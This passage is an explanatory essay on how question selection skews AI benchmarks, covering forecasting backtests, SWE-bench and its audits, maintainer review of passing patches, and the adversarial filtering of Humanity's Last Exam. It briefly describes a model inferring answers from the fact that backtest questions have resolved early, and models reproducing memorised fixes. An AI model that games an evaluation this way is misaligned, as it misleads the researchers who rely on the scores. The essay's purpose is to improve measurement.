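Litigants go to court partly because of what they know privately, whereas people who write forecasting questions mostly use public information that a bot can also find. Prediction markets are more like litigation, because a trade needs two people whose forecasts differ by enough to cover the fees. Selection is also harder to correct for in forecasting questions than in lawsuits. Courts can at least count the suits people file, but there is no list of all the events that someone could have asked about, so researchers have no complete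 set of events to weight the questions towards.

The mix of questions in a benchmark can also determine which forecaster scores better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but gives 50% to every coin flip, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another gives 5% to every rare event but lowers the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, and wins with an average of about 0.10. With 10 coin flips and 90 rare events, the averages would be 0.025 and 0.058, and the first forecaster would win. The ranking switches when coin flips make up about a third of the test.

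A tie between bots and people on questions that people found uncertain may not hold on other questions. If bots make mistakes about events that any person would find obvious, most of those mistakes won't show up in the contest. Neither will any advantage bots have on dull questions that no person would bother to research. Without a set of unfiltered questions, we can't tell which side the selection favours.

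### When the answer decides whether a question counts

The deadline adds a different filter. Suppose that on 1 January 2026 someone writes 100 questions asking whether various events will happen before 2031, and each event has a 30% chance. By the end of the year, six have happened. Those six questions resolve to "yes", and the other 94 stay open because a "no" cannot become final until 2031. If a researcher builds a test from the resolved questions, every answer is "yes". On that test, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 30% for each question gets a Brier score of 0.49 (lower is better), while someone who knew nothing but always said 90% gets 0.01.

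Filtering benchmark questions by outcome is a more direct kind of selection than the selection of cases for trial, because the result itself determines whether a question enters the test. It mainly affects backtests, in which researchers give a model only the information available at some past date and ask it questions that have since been resolved. Researchers use backtests because live forecasts can take months or years to score. But a model that detects it is in a backtest can infer some answers from the fact that the questions have been resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a test scored in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was "no".

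They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a widely used dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another dataset. Suppose a model forecast 90% on these questions, where a forecast that ignored the filter would be 30%, and the events all happened. Its average Brier score would improve by 0.018 on the first dataset and 0.048 on the second. The second figure is larger than the 0.04 by which Stiglitz's model beat the base rate on Supreme Court cases. The bias therefore raises the score of a model that exploits the filter and lowers the score of one that ignores it.

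Other researchers write their questions afterwards from news reports, which creates a stronger bias because newspapers report what happened much more often than what didn't. One dataset made this way includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the dataset's questions were too specific in this way, although they call the judgment subjective. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly, although its builders had tried to balance the answers by adding altered questions with the opposite result. Questions about the revenue of companies that have closed, where the answer is zero, are also rare because the press stops writing about those companies.

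Paleka and colleagues propose including a question only if every possible answer could have become final by the scoring date. That rule would remove all 100 questions about 2031. Contests like Metaculus's can avoid the early-answer problem by asking only about events due within the season. But the tie between bots and professionals then applies to forecasts a few months ahead, and is weak evidence of how the two would compare on forecasts five years ahead.

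Paleka and colleagues found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench, which scores models on questions as they resolve. Some of its questions come from prediction sites and others from templates, such as whether conflict in a given region will increase. Templates avoid question writers' preference for uncertain events because they produce a question for every region, regardless of interest. But they also make the mix of questions lopsided, with 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in the bank that Paleka and colleagues examined coming from one database of armed conflicts.

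The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the best AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation, and that the results could shift as more questions resolve. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, points out that 442 of 527 forecasters would have scored better by copying the market price they had been shown. It also found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used for rescaling had moved, although their underlying score had not changed.

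Organisers could publish how many questions people proposed, how many the editors rejected, and how many were still open or cancelled at scoring time. They could also add a small set of questions chosen by a fixed rule, such as every vote scheduled in a given parliament next month. Comparing each model's score on that set with its score on the editors' questions would show whether the editors' choices favour people or machines.

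### Bugs that somebody fixed

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem begins with an issue, which is a bug report or change request, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, merged a fix for it. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own change. It passes if its change satisfies two sets of tests, which it never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is resolved, and the other checks that everything else still works.

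A benchmark built from merged fixes with tests leaves out issues that people abandoned and issues for which the maintainers rejected every fix. It also leaves out issues whose fix came without a test for the bug, because attempts at them couldn't be graded. Suppose a project receives 100 issues and 40 of them end in a merged fix with suitable tests. If an agent (a model that works through a task by itself) solves 32 of the 40, its score is 80%, but its success rate on all 100 could be from 32% to 92%.

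If an agent solves 80% of the problems in a benchmark built from fixed issues, its success rate on all reported issues is probably lower, because people tend to abandon reports that are vague or hard to reproduce. But some neglected issues are easy ones that nobody cared about, and nobody has measured how many there are of each kind. For many other neglected issues, the right response is to change nothing, perhaps because the program is working as intended. Every problem in the benchmark has a fix, so an agent that always writes code never loses marks for failing to recognize when no change is needed.

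Benchmark makers can reasonably defend the merge requirement, because a merged fix shows that the problem was real and that somebody could solve it. To build SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of the benchmark, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 original problems and kept 500. Epoch AI wrote that between 5% and 10% of the problems in the Verified version were faulty, and gave the merge requirement as one of two main reasons the rate was not higher.

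OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82. For example, some tests required a function name that the issue didn't mention, so they rejected correct repairs. Even if the other 362 problems have no faults, those 82 are 16% of the benchmark, which is more than Epoch AI estimated. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit, in February 2026, was 80.9%.

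Merging also publishes the fix in a public project, and developers train their models on public code. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem text word for word, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible without such knowledge. Abandoned issues have no published solution to memorise, so the filter selects the problems that are open to memorisation.

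### What maintainers thought of the passing code

Passing tests is a proxy for whether a maintainer would accept a change, which matters more to a project. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested maintainer acceptance directly. METR, which evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five models, including 265 that had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

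METR also had the reviewers assess 47 of the original human fixes, all of which maintainers had once merged. They accepted only 68%. Some of these rejections are to be expected, because whether a fix is merged depends partly on luck. Fixes that happened to get a lenient review are more likely to enter the benchmark than those that got a strict one, so a second review will reject some of the fixes in it. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

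After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points without it, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. Anyone who reads a score of 60% as meaning that 60% of the changes are ready to use will therefore overestimate how many are.

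METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also worked without the usual automatic checks, though METR's instruction to overlook missing tests helped the models.

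METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good code. METR's maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue (3.7%), while OpenAI found faults in most of the problems it audited. Both can be right, because weaker models fail mostly through their own mistakes, while a model that can solve nearly every sound problem fails mainly on the broken ones, and OpenAI looked at those remaining failures. Each audit could also miss some faults. Reviewing failed code can reveal tests that are too strict but not tests that let bad code pass, and reviewing passing code can reveal weak tests but not overly strict ones.

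In its February post OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, also built from projects' past changes. Top scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Engineers reviewed only the 286 of its 731 problems that an automatic screen had flagged, and marked 249 as broken. The figure would be higher if the screen missed any broken problems. OpenAI attributes the faults to contributors and maintainers having written the issues, fixes and tests for each other, often over long discussions, so the three do not always match. It would rather have experienced developers write new problems for the benchmark. That would avoid the merge filter, but the developers' own ideas of a good problem would then determine which problems are included.

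Another response is to change what counts as success. FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, contains 132 private tasks in real open-source projects and grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, reports a top score of 46%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Its tasks differ from those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the gap between 46% and 80.3% does not measure the effect of the stricter standard. Measuring that effect would require grading the same changes both ways, as METR did.

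Builders of such benchmarks could also report how many issues each project received in the same period and how many led to a merged fix. A random sample of the issues that didn't, say 200, would be even more useful. Maintainers could judge each model's responses to them, including those that leave the code unchanged, and this would narrow the range of 32% to 92% in the example to an estimate.

### Questions that six models had to fail

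Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Each question submitted by a contributor was tested on several leading models, which were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no images. To be accepted, a question with an exact answer had to defeat every model, but a multiple-choice question could be answered correctly by one.

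Allowing one correct answer makes sense because a model can be right by chance. If six models guess at random on questions with five options, all six will be wrong on about 26% of them (0.8⁶). Requiring every model to be wrong would discard about three-quarters of these questions, while allowing one correct answer keeps 66%.

Phan and colleagues report that contributors made over 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which stumped the models, and that 2,500 questions remained after expert review and further selection. Some attempts may be revisions of the same question, since contributors could make a question harder and try again if it proved too easy.

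The models used in the filter then scored very low on the finished exam, and the best score on the full set in the paper was 8%. The paper calls the low scores "partially by design". The filter models got some questions right only because their answers vary, since a model may fail a question when the filter is running and answer it correctly the next time.

This makes their scores a poor starting point for measuring progress. Suppose models X and Y each answer 60% of a pool of 1,000 questions correctly. X always gets 500 right, always gets 300 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time. The builders keep only the questions that X fails on one attempt, which are the 300 it always gets wrong and about 100 of the 200 it sometimes gets right. On the finished exam, X gets about 50 of the 400 right, because it answers about half of those 100 correctly on a second attempt. Y, which fails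 on different questions, might get 150 right.

| | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 400 that X failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, used in the filter | 60% | 12.5% |
| Model Y, not used in the filter | 60% | 37.5% |

The filter lowers both models' scores, but it lowers X's much more, so someone comparing X's 12.5% with Y's 37.5% would overestimate how much Y improved on X. A later model from X's developer may also be affected more than a rival's, because models trained on similar data tend to have similar gaps.

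In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% on the exam. The rise from 8% overstates progress, because the filter lowered the starting point and the early models had no tools. But most of the rise must be real, since choosing questions that the leading models of 2024 had failed makes the exam harder for later models too. Scores of models released after the filter are much more comparable with one another than with the scores of the six models used to filter the questions.

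This kind of filter also lets in questions with wrong official answers, because every competent model will appear to fail them. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 1,400 of the 13,000 questions the models failed, or nearly 11%. Expert reviewers should catch many of these, and Phan and colleagues audited the questions again after release. But any remaining errors reduce the best models' scores most, because those models get most of the sound questions right.

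The builders filtered the exam again after publishing it. According to Scale Labs, they used search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Perplexity's Sonar models to find questions that models could look up on the web, removed those questions, and replaced some from a backup pool. The later exam is therefore selected against these search models too, and scores from before and after the change cover slightly different questions.

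The defence of filtering is that an exam every model passes is useless for comparing them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, reports that models had passed 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That is a good reason to want hard questions, and the filter does little harm when ranking later models, but the need for hard questions does not make the first scores a fair baseline. Phan and colleagues also keep a private set of later contributions, which helps show whether models have memorised the public questions, but they selected that set for difficulty too.

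Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in its index in October 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the exam as a legacy test. The replacement, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions from the original, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. The size of that gap depends on the even split, because both models got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but Opus 5.5 got 58% of the knowledge questions right and Astra 50%. If four-fifths of the questions had tested reasoning, Opus 5.5 would have scored 74% and Astra about 72%.

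### A filter that readers can undo

The same index includes a filtered version of CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics. Of the full test's 70 questions, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra leads with 72%, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 61%.

This filter is the reverse of the one for Humanity's Last Exam. It removes questions that models always solved, where the other removed questions that at least one or two models had solved once. Because the seven models' results on the missing questions are known, a reader can put them back. A model among the seven that scored 72% on the hard questions would score

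(0.72 × 40 + 30) / 70 = 84%

on the full test, and one that scored 61% would score 78%, if they kept solving the 30. Every one of the seven gets the same 30 extra points, so the filter widens the gaps between them but can't change their order. A weaker model may fail some of the easy questions, in which case the hard set conceals part of its weakness. With 45%, Kimi K3.1 Pro would score at most 69% on all 70 questions.

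The published counts for Humanity's Last Exam are not enough to calculate what each model would have scored before filtering. Tens of thousands of attempts failed the filter because at least one model answered them correctly, but the counts do not show which models or how many. Readers could calculate the scores if the builders released each model's answers to the rejected questions. Some contributors may not want their rejected questions made public, but a table of right and wrong answers without the question text would be enough.

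A random sample of questions that reached expert review without first being filtered by the models would be better, since it would also work for models that did not exist when the builders ran the filter. In the example with X and Y, both models would score about 60% on 200 such questions, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. That is precise enough to show that most of the 25-point gap on the filtered exam came from the choice of questions.
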